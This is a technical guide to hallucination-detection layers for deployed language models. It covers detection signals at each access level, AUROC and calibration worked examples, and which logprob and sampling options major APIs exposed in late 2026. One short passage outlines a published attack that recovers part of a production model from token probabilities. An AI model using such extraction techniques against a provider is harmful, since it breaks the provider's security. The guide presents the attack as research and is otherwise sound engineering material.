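# Trust and verification layers for deployed language models: how white-box and black-box signals divide the work

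## What a verification layer does and how its accuracy is measured

A verification layer is software that scores each output of a deployed language model for the risk that it is wrong, then acts on the score. It sits between the model and the recipient, which may be a person using a chat window or another program that will carry out an instruction. Such layers exist because language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, and no one can prove in advance that a given model will answer correctly.

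The idea is older than language models. In runtime verification, a branch of software engineering, a monitor checks a system's behaviour while it runs, for cases where a full proof before release isn't feasible. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes the same approach for language models, in which the monitor treats the model as an opaque component, checks its output, and makes the system retry or abstain when an output fails. A classical monitor checks behaviour against a formal rule and returns a definite verdict, but most answers in plain language have no such rule, so the layer has to use a score.

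The running example is a company assistant that answers employees' questions from what it learned in training, from company documents and from queries it runs on company databases. It gives 100,000 answers a day, of which 5% (5,000) are wrong. These figures are invented for illustration.

### Signal, threshold and action

Every verification layer computes a number, called the signal, for each output. When the signal is above a threshold, the layer intervenes by taking an action.

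Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, built a clear example of a verification layer at Amazon, for assistants that call software tools. A small classifier reads the model's internal state as it writes a tool call and returns a probability *p* that the call is wrong. The researchers pick a threshold τ on validation data. If *p* exceeds τ, the system blocks the call, asks the user to confirm it, falls back on another choice or prompts the model again. Otherwise the call runs. The usual actions differ slightly for question answering. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, list refusing to answer, warning the user and searching for better evidence.

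The signal estimates only how likely an error is, so the threshold and the action have to account for how much harm the error would do. *RADE* (2026) contrasts a request to rewrite a meeting note with one that may need authorization checks, a verifier and possibly a human, and examines when each of these is worth using, given the likelihood and consequence of a wrong answer. The company assistant could reasonably use the same signal for all its traffic, with a far lower threshold for payroll questions than for meeting notes.

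### How a model produces an answer, and what each level of access exposes

A language model generates text in tokens, which are pieces of text often three or four characters long. To produce the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation or hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Healy and colleagues tested, this vector has 4,096 entries. The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is usually random, the same question can get different answers.

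The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its *T* tokens, each given the text before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In practice, software adds up the logarithms of these factors, called log-probabilities or logprobs. The sum measures how likely the model was to write that exact string, not how likely the string is to be true. Farquhar and colleagues point out that "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability between them although they mean the same thing.

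Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of 16 error detectors, sort detectors by how much of this process they need:

| Access | What the layer can use | Example of a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The text that the model returns, including repeated answers | Verbalized confidence (the model's own statement of how sure it is); agreement among several answers |
| Gray-box | The text and the token probabilities | Average log-probability of the answer |
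| White-box | All of the above, plus activations and attention patterns (the weights with which each token's computation draws on other tokens) | A probe, that is, a small classifier trained on activations to predict "this answer is wrong" |

Usage of these terms varies in borderline cases. *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, classifies access to embeddings (vectors that represent text) as grey-box. A method can also have versions at two access levels. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of repeated answers are spread, normally weights the answers by their token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues also give a version that only counts answers and performed about as well.

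The access levels are nested, since anyone who can read activations can normally read probabilities and text too. Providers differ in what they expose, and the signals differ in how much computation and work they require. If the company assistant generates five more answers to every question to compare them, it produces 500,000 extra answers a day. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, but someone has to host the model in a way that exposes them and collect labelled answers to train the probe. Li and colleagues found that richer access raised the best achievable result but did not guarantee that a given detector would improve. A builder therefore has to weigh what each access level can detect that the others cannot against the resources it requires.

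### Four kinds of failure

A hallucination is any fluent output that is false or unsupported by the material the model was given. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides hallucinations into factuality errors, which contradict real-world facts or cannot be verified against established knowledge, and faithfulness errors, which include conflicts with the context the user supplied. A finer division helps when choosing signals.

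Some wrong answers, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next. In their study, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly named KRAS G12C as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes wrongly named KRAS G12D. Asking the same question several times reveals these errors because the answers disagree.

A consistent error is a wrong answer that a model repeats with the same meaning each time. For example, one benchmark response in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* gives the number of EU member states using the euro as 19, where the annotation gives 20. If a model returns 19 on every attempt, comparing its answers won't reveal the error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) takes the greedy answer (the one that results from always choosing the most probable token) and 15 random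 samples, and classes an error as consistent if all 16 answers are wrong and entail one another. This definition is strict. Consistency must be a matter of degree, but a single deviating sample means the error no longer counts as consistent.

An answer can also be unfaithful to a document the model was given. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a source text in which an illness affected 100 people (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". The prompt already contains the evidence needed to catch this mistake, so a check can compare the two texts without access to the model's internals.

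Faulty tool calls are the remaining kind. A tool is a function or database that the model invokes by writing its name and arguments. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a manufacturing assistant that was asked about defects at a bonding station. The model invented a plausible identifier for the station, the query returned zero rows, and the assistant told the user that quality there was excellent. Across 72 tool calls with free-text parameters, the model fabricated 43% of the identifiers.

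Plain software can reject many faulty tool calls. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a check that compares each call with a registry of tools and rejects it if the tool does not exist, an argument is missing or undeclared, or a value has the wrong type. The invented station identifier would have passed because the parameter accepted any string. A registry also misses two cases that Healy and colleagues describe, in which the model calls a real tool that does not suit the request or makes up a result without calling the tool.

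These kinds overlap. A model can misread a document the same way on every attempt, and it can invent a different identifier each time it calls a tool. Separating the kinds is still useful because a different check suits each one.

### Recall, precision and the false positive rate

Suppose the company assistant's layer flags 6,000 answers in a day, and reviewers later establish which ones were wrong:

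| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Released | 2,000 | 92,000 | 94,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Suppose a verification layer checks 100,000 answers, of which 5,000 are wrong, and flags 6,000, of which 3,000 are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the layer flags, which is 3,000 of 5,000, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, which is 3,000 of 6,000, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of correct answers that the layer flags, which is 3,000 of 95,000, or about 3.2%. Precision depends on how common errors are as well as on the detector, so a figure measured on a test set does not apply where the error rate is different.

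Plain accuracy is nearly useless here. The layer in the table classifies 95,000 of the 100,000 answers correctly, so it is 95% accurate, but so is a layer that never flags anything.

All three measures assume correct labels, but labels can contain errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* re-examined a standard dataset of answers based on documents and found 676 in which the original annotators had marked no error but the refined annotation marked at least one. The passenger count was among the errors they had missed. A detector that flags such an answer is given a false positive when it is scored against the original labels.

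### AUROC by hand

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, because the layer flags more wrong answers and more correct ones. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate over all thresholds, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the detector's performance without fixing a threshold.

The area has a simpler meaning. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet: draw one correct and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the detector ranks them the right way round. AUROC is how often the bet wins. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With *W* for the set of wrong answers, *C* for the correct ones and *r* for the risk score, the pairwise formula in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) becomes

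$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|W|\,|C|}\sum_{i \in W}\sum_{j \in C}\left[\mathbf{1}\{r_i > r_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{r_i = r_j\}\right]$$

where each bracket is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. Take two wrong and three correct answers, scored by two detectors:

| Answer | Truth | Risk, detector A | Risk, detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.04 |
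| 3 | correct | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 4 | correct | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 5 | correct | 0.10 | 0.01 |

There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. Under detector A, answer 1 scores above all three correct answers, for three wins. Answer 2 scores above answers 4 and 5 but below answer 3, for two wins and a loss. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. If answer 4 had also scored 0.40, its tie with answer 2 would have counted as half a win, and the AUROC would have been 4.5/6 = 0.75.

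AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would choose. At a false positive rate of 20%, for example, the company assistant would flag 19,000 correct answers a day. Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely in recall at the false positive rates of 1% or 3% that reviewers could handle, so a builder also needs to know the recall at the intended operating point.

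### Calibration

Detector B's scores are detector A's divided by ten, so it ranks the answers in the same order and equally well, with an AUROC of 0.83. But its scores badly underestimate the risk, averaging 4.6% when two of the five answers (40%) are wrong.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities of error and observed frequencies of error. Five answers are too few to establish it; the test needs groups. If the layer gives 10,000 of the assistant's answers a risk of 2%, about 200 of them should turn out wrong, and if 1,500 do, the layer badly understates risk in that range. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts *N* answers into bins *b* by stated risk, takes the gap between the mean stated risk and the observed error rate in each, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers *n_b* in each bin:

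$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{error rate}(b) - \text{mean risk}(b)\,\bigr|$$

A low ECE does not show that a detector can tell right answers from wrong ones. If 5% of the company assistant's answers are wrong, a detector that assigns a 5% risk to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of answers is tied. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, recommend calibration scores such as ECE and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for wrong, 0 for correct). The Brier score does distinguish the two detectors above, at about 0.17 for A and 0.35 for B. But a low Brier score can be misleading when errors are rare. The constant detector scores 0.0475, only slightly better than the 0.05 for always predicting zero risk.

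Researchers disagree about which property to report. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC on the ground that raw signals, such as a model's stated confidence, often have no meaningful scale. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment, and complain that none of the nine recent model reports they reviewed gives any calibration figure. Which property matters depends on how the layer uses the score. If the company can review 2,000 answers a day and picks the riskiest, only the ranking matters. The score must be a calibrated probability if the company uses it to compare the expected damage of an error with the price of a check.

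Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. A builder can use labelled answers to fit a strictly increasing function that maps raw scores to better probabilities. Healy and colleagues do this with temperature scaling, which adjusts the scores by a single fitted factor. Such a function keeps the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, the same, so a detector that ranks badly needs a better signal.

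An AUROC also depends on which errors the test set contains. On science questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, Tan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.88 for semantic entropy when the wrong answers varied between samples, but 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, when the wrong answers stayed the same (consistent errors). The AUROC of a probe trained on the same kind of data also fell, from 0.92 to 0.79. Because AUROC is an average over wrong answers, and assuming the correct answers in both tests are similar, semantic entropy's overall AUROC would be about 0.84 if one wrong answer in ten were a consistent error and 0.67 if half were. Tan and colleagues also found that across the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, varying errors became much rarer as model size increased, while consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. An AUROC measured on a small model may therefore overstate how well semantic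 entropy will work on a larger one.

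## Find out which signals the deployment exposes

A detector that needs log-probabilities cannot run on an endpoint that doesn't return them, even if it did well on a benchmark. A builder therefore needs to find out which signals the deployment exposes before choosing among them. The table covers the usual deployments, with one recent model for each of the three large commercial APIs.

| Deployment | Text | Repeated samples | Temperature control | Logprobs | Reasoning text | Activations |
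|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider running its own model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full | Yes |
| Company hosting open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full | Yes, with work on the serving software |
| Open weights hosted by a third party | Yes | Yes | Usually | If the host enables them | Usually full | Rarely |
| OpenAI API, GPT-6 Astra (October 2026) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Summary at most | No |
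| Anthropic API, Claude Opus 5 (August 2026) | Yes | Yes | No | Assume none | Summary on request | No |
| Google API, Gemini 3.6 Flash (August 2026) | Yes | Yes, one per call | Ignored | No | Some, on request | No |
| Finished chat product | Yes | By hand | No | No | Whatever the screen shows | No |

Temperature is a number that divides the model's raw token scores before the software turns them into probabilities. With a value near 0, the software selects the most probable token almost every time. A higher value makes it select less probable tokens more often. Reasoning text is the intermediate text that some models generate before the answer.

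### Self-hosted models, rented endpoints and chat products

A provider that serves its own model can read everything the model computes and can also stop it mid-answer. For example, OpenAI's *Model guidance* says that classifiers for cyber and biology misuse review GPT-5.6's output as it is generated, and that generation sometimes pauses for several seconds for these checks. Customers experience a refusal or a delay, and the guidance mentions no score they could use in their own verification layer.

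A company that hosts open weights has the same access in principle, but its serving software returns only what the developers built in. For example, Hugging Face's server program, Text Generation Inference (TGI), returns logprobs for the output tokens when the caller requests details, according to a forum answer in *Add scores output from TGI*. It returns logprobs for the prompt only if the operator enabled them when starting the server. A layer needs these prompt logprobs to score text that the model did not write. TGI does not normally return scores for every token in the vocabulary, and getting activations usually requires changing the software.

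A third-party host exposes less than the same model would on the company's own machines because the host controls that start-up switch and the customer controls only the request. In the same thread, a user who ran TGI in a container on Google's Vertex AI cloud platform had to read the container's start-up script to see how it launched the server. A company that needs activations can rent machines instead of an endpoint and start the server itself.

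A finished chat product exposes the fewest signals. A user can regenerate an answer, but software has no supported way to request ten samples or set a parameter. A layer around such a product can do little more than compare the visible text with documents or pass it to a second model.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in late 2026

OpenAI's documentation confirms user reports that it rejects logprob requests when reasoning is on. According to *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 accept temperature and logprobs only when reasoning effort is set to `none`, and return an error otherwise. The older GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano return an error for these parameters at every reasoning setting. As of 22 October 2026, OpenAI likewise tells developers in *Using GPT-6* to remove both parameters from every request whose reasoning effort is not `none`.

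GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept `none`, and OpenAI lists it for GPT-6.1 Terra as well. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept it, so neither returns logprobs under any setting. By 22 November 2026, OpenAI had added GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to the models that reject `none`. If the GPT-6 rule also applies to them, they return no logprobs either.

A company could get a gray-box signal, logprobs, by switching to a smaller model and setting reasoning to `none`. It may then have more errors to catch, since OpenAI recommends `none` for tasks that do not benefit from reasoning. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can call functions through Chat Completions, the older of OpenAI's two main interfaces, only at `none`. Using tools with reasoning requires the newer Responses API and does not provide logprobs.

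OpenAI never returns the raw reasoning through its API, though it bills customers for the hidden tokens as output. Customers receive the exact number of reasoning tokens for each request, which a verification layer could record as a crude signal of difficulty. On Azure, where Microsoft resells OpenAI's models, customers can ask for a summary of the reasoning, but Microsoft does not guarantee one for every request, so a check that depends on the summary needs a way to proceed without it.

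Anthropic handles temperature and reasoning similarly as of 31 August 2026. According to its *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets temperature to anything but the default. The model reasons by default, but the response leaves the reasoning text empty. The customer can request a readable summary. The instructions for moving to Opus 5 from Opus 4.8 and 4.7 do not mention token probabilities. Anthropic's API did not return them for earlier Claude models, so a builder should assume it does not return them for Opus 5 unless a test request shows otherwise.

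Google offered logprobs and then withdrew them. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) introduced them in July 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on Vertex AI, with up to 20 alternatives per token. He recommended them for decisions a verification layer makes, such as accepting a classification only if the model gave it a probability above 90%. Users report in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also returned logprobs, until requests that had worked suddenly began to fail.

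In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether the missing support was a bug or a decision. The reply, posted by 26 August 2026, was that the 3.X models no longer return logprobs and that this is "WAI" ("working as intended"). This supports the reports that recent Gemini models lost the feature, but a forum reply is weaker evidence than reference documentation, and this one doesn't settle whether Gemini 4 returns logprobs.

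Logprob access was also unreliable on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It still worked there for J_Kvt, but one user in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* lost it overnight without changing their code, and another in that discussion said it had come and gone for almost a year. Google's newer Interactions API may not offer logprobs at all. A developer who was moving to it reports in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that its configuration has no logprob fields.

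Google has also reduced control over sampling. Google's *Gemini 3 デベロッパー ガイド*, the Japanese edition of its developer guide, strongly recommends leaving temperature at 1.0 on all Gemini 3 models. Software developer Vincent Schmalbach, citing Google's migration guide, reports on his blog that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept a temperature setting but ignore it. EvoLink, a vendor, says that Gemini 3.X models do not support multiple candidate answers per call, so each repeated sample needs its own request. For reasoning, an unofficial parameter list by mixaill76 includes an option that adds thought text to the response.

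A builder who cannot set the temperature can still sample repeatedly, because the default setting produces varied answers. But they cannot get the greedy answer that Tan and colleagues' test for consistent errors requires, or raise the temperature to draw out more variation.

### Why providers withhold signals

Token probabilities can reveal part of the model. Carlini and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A model computes its raw token scores *z* by multiplying the last layer's vector *h* by a fixed matrix *W*:

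$$z = W h$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, *z* has about 128,000 entries, one for each token in the vocabulary, but *h* has only 4,096. Every *z* therefore lies in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions. Someone who collects enough score vectors through an API can work out the size of *h* and recover *W* up to an unknown linear transformation. Returning only the few most probable tokens did not prevent this, because another option let customers raise any token's score until the API returned it. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers disclosed the attack.

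Copying is a broader concern, because a competitor can train a model on another model's outputs, and each output is more informative if it comes with the probabilities of the alternatives or the reasoning behind it. Preventing this is a plausible motive for withholding both, but for logprobs the motive is an inference. Neither OpenAI's guides for GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason for the restriction. *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* contains only speculation from participants, including a claim that OpenAI used to return altered probabilities to hide information.

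Providers have been more open about restricting access to reasoning text. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said it was not showing the raw reasoning for reasons of user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring that reasoning. Microsoft warns Azure customers that trying to extract raw reasoning other than through the summary option may breach its acceptable use policy and lead to restrictions or suspension, so a verification layer should not depend on prompts that try to extract it.

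There may also be a technical reason, though this too is inference. After long hidden reasoning *r*, the probabilities of the visible answer *y* to a prompt *x* measure *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*), not *p*(*y* | *x*). If the reasoning has already reached an answer, the model will write it with high probability whether or not it is right. Logprobs for the visible text would then be a poorer warning of errors than they are for a model that answers directly.

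### Latency, streaming, cost, retention and model changes

An endpoint may expose a signal that the product has no time to use. Interactive services have strict limits on the time to the first token and the time between tokens, and Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in Cloud*, observe that surveys of safety guardrails largely ignore these limits. Suppose the company assistant takes four seconds to answer and users will tolerate five. A judge model that needs three seconds to read the finished answer would exceed that limit. Repeated samples fit only if the company generates them in parallel and the slowest one finishes early enough to leave time for comparing them. A probe adds little delay because it reuses activations the model has already computed.

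With streaming, users see text before the answer is complete, and the layer can't withhold a sentence they have already read. Any signal that needs the whole answer, such as semantic entropy or a judge's verdict, can then only trigger a correction or a warning. The layer can hold text back and release it a sentence at a time, but users wait longer for the first words. A score computed token by token can stop the answer partway if the deployment exposes it during generation. This was impossible for Gemini even when logprobs worked, because Vertex AI returned them only for non-streaming requests, according to Pydantic's documentation for its software library. Very long answers can require streaming. According to Promptfoo's *Google Vertex*, Gemini 4 Argon stops at 32,768 output tokens without streaming and at 65,536 with it.

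This constraint mostly doesn't apply to tool calls. No one needs to read a database query as the model writes it, so the company assistant can hold the call until every check has finished and still stream the final answer.

Cost per call matters most for repeated sampling. Anthropic charges $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5 and bills reasoning tokens even when it does not return the text. For the company assistant, five extra answers per question, at 300 visible tokens each, would cost $3,750 a day in output alone. If the model also generates 1,000 reasoning tokens per answer, the cost rises to $16,250 a day. Both token counts are invented, but the reasoning count may well be low, since OpenAI's models can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a problem. At these prices, most companies would sample only a selected part of their traffic.

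Data retention rules affect signals that need stored examples. A company that is not allowed to keep its employees' questions and answers cannot use them as labelled data to train a probe or calibrate a score, though it can still compute a signal and discard the text. Using a judge model run by another provider sends the text to one more recipient, and some models have retention conditions of their own. Cloudflare's *Claude Opus 5* says that Opus 5 has no data retention requirement for general access, unlike Claude Fable 5, so a company that forbids retention by the provider could use Opus 5 as a judge but not Fable 5.

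Customers with Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not store their requests, also cannot read the model's reasoning. OpenAI returns it encrypted, and customers can send it back to continue the conversation. Data rules can also tighten the latency budget. OpenAI's Fast mode does not support EU data residency for GPT-6 Astra, so a company that needs both has to use another model.

Model changes undermine any threshold or probe fitted to one model. Some of these changes are documented. OpenAI's `gpt-5.6` is an alias that currently points to GPT-5.6 Sol, and customers can avoid depending on it by requesting the full name. When Opus 5 refuses a request, Anthropic lets customers have it sent automatically to another model, which can be Opus 4.8 for cyber-related refusals. A layer calibrated on Opus 5 would then score another model's answers, so it should log which model produced each one.

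Changes in routing are harder to see. APIYI, a reseller of API access, describes a test it ran on 2 September 2026 in *On GPT-5.4+, tool calling with an explicit reasoning effort can be rejected* (2026). Requests that combined tools with an explicit reasoning effort failed at all four levels tested, from low to extra high, but whether a given request failed also depended on its upstream route, so the same model could accept a request and later reject it. Black-box signals can still be computed after such changes, although their thresholds may need refitting.

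### Test the endpoint before designing around it

A deployment may accept a parameter without applying it. Claude Opus 5 rejects a non-default temperature with an error, but OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that requests for Claude Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter succeed while the setting has no effect. OpenAI users reported a similar problem with logprobs in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. They tested four models with reasoning off, varying one option at a time. When they set only the number of alternative tokens, the request succeeded but returned no logprobs. When they also asked for the logprob field, requests for one alternative worked, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned a server error for two or more. In a later test with 20 alternatives, GPT-5.4 succeeded but GPT-5.4 mini failed.

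A builder can run the same kind of test in an afternoon:

1. Start from the exact production request, including the model name, region, reasoning effort, tools, output format and streaming. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user received nine token logprobs for a plain reply from GPT-5.1 and an empty list after requiring the reply to follow a fixed data format.
2. Record what leaves the company's own software. NeMo Guardrails, a library from NVIDIA for adding checks to language models, removes the temperature setting before it calls OpenAI's reasoning models.
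3. Add one option at a time and record the status code, the error message and whether the expected field contains data.
4. Check that each option has an effect. For temperature, ask for a random first name 30 times at the lowest setting and 30 times at the highest, then count the distinct names. If the two counts are similar, the endpoint is probably ignoring the setting. For logprobs, check that the returned tokens join up into the returned text and that the probabilities of the alternatives at each position add up to no more than 1.
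5. Send one question ten times in parallel. Check that the answers are not identical copies from a cache, and record the billed tokens and the time to the slowest answer.
6. Repeat the test at the expected volume and at different times of day. Earlier Gemini models had a daily cap on requests with logprobs, which one user in *Get logprobs at output token level* hit after three calls.
7. For open weights, ask the host which options it sets when starting the server. If the design includes a probe, confirm that the software can return the activations of the chosen layer for a real request.
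8. Schedule the test to run every day and decide in advance what the layer does when a signal disappears. It must treat an empty logprob list as a missing score. If the code averages the list and substitutes zero when it is empty, the result is the logarithm of 1, and every answer will appear certain.

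## Score an answer from its text, repeated samples and token probabilities

Depending on what the endpoint returns, a builder can use up to four signals without access to activations. Two compare repeated answers to the same question, one uses the logprobs of a single answer, and one is the model's stated confidence.

| Signal | What it needs | Extra work per answer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
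| Sampling consistency | Repeated samples | 4 to 20 more answers, plus a comparison of each sentence with each sample | Misses errors that the samples repeat |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated samples; logprobs optional | About 10 more answers, plus 18 to 90 checks of whether one answer implies another | Misses consistent errors; separates answers that differ only in detail |
| Token probabilities | Logprobs | Almost none | Flags unusual wording |
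| Verbalized confidence | Text | A few more tokens, or one short call | Gives a high number for nearly everything |

As a running example, suppose an employee asks the company assistant how long they have to submit an expense claim. The correct answer is 30 days.

### Sampling consistency: SelfCheckGPT

When a model has learned a fact, its answers tend to repeat it, whereas invented details tend to change from one answer to the next. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this observation into a detector that needs only text:

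1. Generate the answer that the user will see. The researchers used temperature 0.
2. Send the same prompt *N* more times at temperature 1. They used *N* = 20.
3. Split the answer into sentences.
4. Compare each sentence with each sample and give the pair a score from 0 (the sample supports the sentence) to 1 (it does not).
5. Average the *N* scores for each sentence. To score the whole answer, average over its sentences.

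The researchers tried five ways of doing step 4. The two best use a second model. One is a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small classifier that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For sentence *r_i* and samples *S*¹ to *S^N*, the score is

$$S_{\text{NLI}}(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S^n)$$

where the probability weighs contradiction only against entailment and ignores the neutral class. The other variant prompts a language model to answer whether the sample supports the sentence, and counts "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. If 14 of 20 samples get a "no", five get a "yes" and one reply is unusable, the sentence scores 14.5/20, or about 0.73.

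To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences. The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing scores the percentage of sentences in the target class. Since 73% of the sentences contained an error, guessing scored 73.0 at finding errors. The prompt variant scored 93.4, the NLI variant 92.5, and GPT-3's average token log-probability 83.2. Picking out the correct sentences was harder. Guessing scored 27.0, the prompt variant 67.1, the NLI variant 66.1, and average log-probability 54.0. The ordering is informative, but the scores would not carry over to the company assistant, which is wrong 5% of the time.

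The prompt variant requires many model calls. The passages averaged eight sentences, so 20 samples require 160 comparisons per passage. If the company assistant wrote answers of that length and checked all of them, it would make 16 million comparison calls a day. Using four samples instead of 20 would avoid most of these calls, and it lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.783 to 0.765. Another variant takes much less computation and needs no second model. It finds the token in the sentence that occurs least often across the samples, and it scored 85.6 at finding errors.

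Besides missing errors that the samples repeat, the method can flag true statements. The prompt variant returns "no" when a sample omits a detail, so a correct detail that few samples mention scores as if it were invented. The method also gives each sentence a single score, even when the sentence mixes true and false statements. For example, "Claims are due within 60 days and need a receipt" gets one score, although the deadline is wrong and the receipt requirement is right.

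Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, need only one answer and no logprobs, but they do need labelled examples. They pass the answer through a separate embedding model, which turns each token into a vector. They then fit two linear models, one on correct answers and one on hallucinated answers, to predict each vector from the one before, and classify a new answer by which model predicts it better. They report results that match or beat those of methods that need more computation. However, their biography test used only 32 passages, and they chose the threshold that maximized each reported F1 score, which makes that score look better than it would in use.

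### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues compute semantic entropy in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. They drew ten at temperature 1.
2. Put answers with the same meaning into one cluster. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. A one-word answer such as "Paris" can therefore match a full sentence.
3. Estimate the probability *P*(*c* | *x*) of each cluster *c* for the question *x*, and compute the entropy:

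$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

Suppose that six of the assistant's ten answers to the expenses question say 30 days, three say 60 and one says 14. If each cluster's probability is its share of the answers, the entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

The score is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings get the maximum, ln 10 = 2.30, while ten with the same meaning get 0, whether that meaning is right or wrong. If the company shortened the deadline from 60 days to 30 after the model's training ended, the assistant might answer "60 days" every time and get 0, the best possible score. In a news release from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar described confident, systematic failures as the most dangerous kind.

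The calculation above is the discrete version, which only counts answers, so it works with any endpoint that returns text. The standard version also uses token probabilities. It gives each answer a probability, normally adjusted for length, sums these within each cluster, and divides by the total so that the clusters add up to 1. Suppose the ten answers all have different wording, and the adjusted probability is 0.8 for each answer that says 30 days, 0.5 for each that says 60 and 0.2 for the one that says 14. The clusters then sum to 4.8, 1.5 and 0.2. Dividing by the total gives 0.74, 0.23 and 0.03, and the entropy falls to 0.67. The two versions performed about equally well in the study, so semantic entropy is still practical without logprobs.

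Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and school arithmetic. They used 400 test questions for each of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, and withheld the source passages to make errors more common. They graded a separate answer generated at temperature 0.1. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a different answer. The average for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. But the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models tested answered in a single sentence without long reasoning, so this stability does not show how the method performs on current reasoning models.

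Long answers need an extra step because two correct biographies can mention different facts and so not entail each other. The researchers split each biography into factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers per question, computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged over the questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4 biographies of 21 people, this gave a higher AUROC than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

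Clustering can itself cause errors. In one case from the study, the model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital television service to 1 October 1998 in some answers and only to 1998 in others. The year does not entail the exact date, so the method put these answers into separate clusters and wrongly predicted an error. For the company assistant, "30 days" and "30 days from the date of purchase" could end up in separate clusters for the same reason. A builder should read a few dozen clusters from real traffic before trusting the scores.

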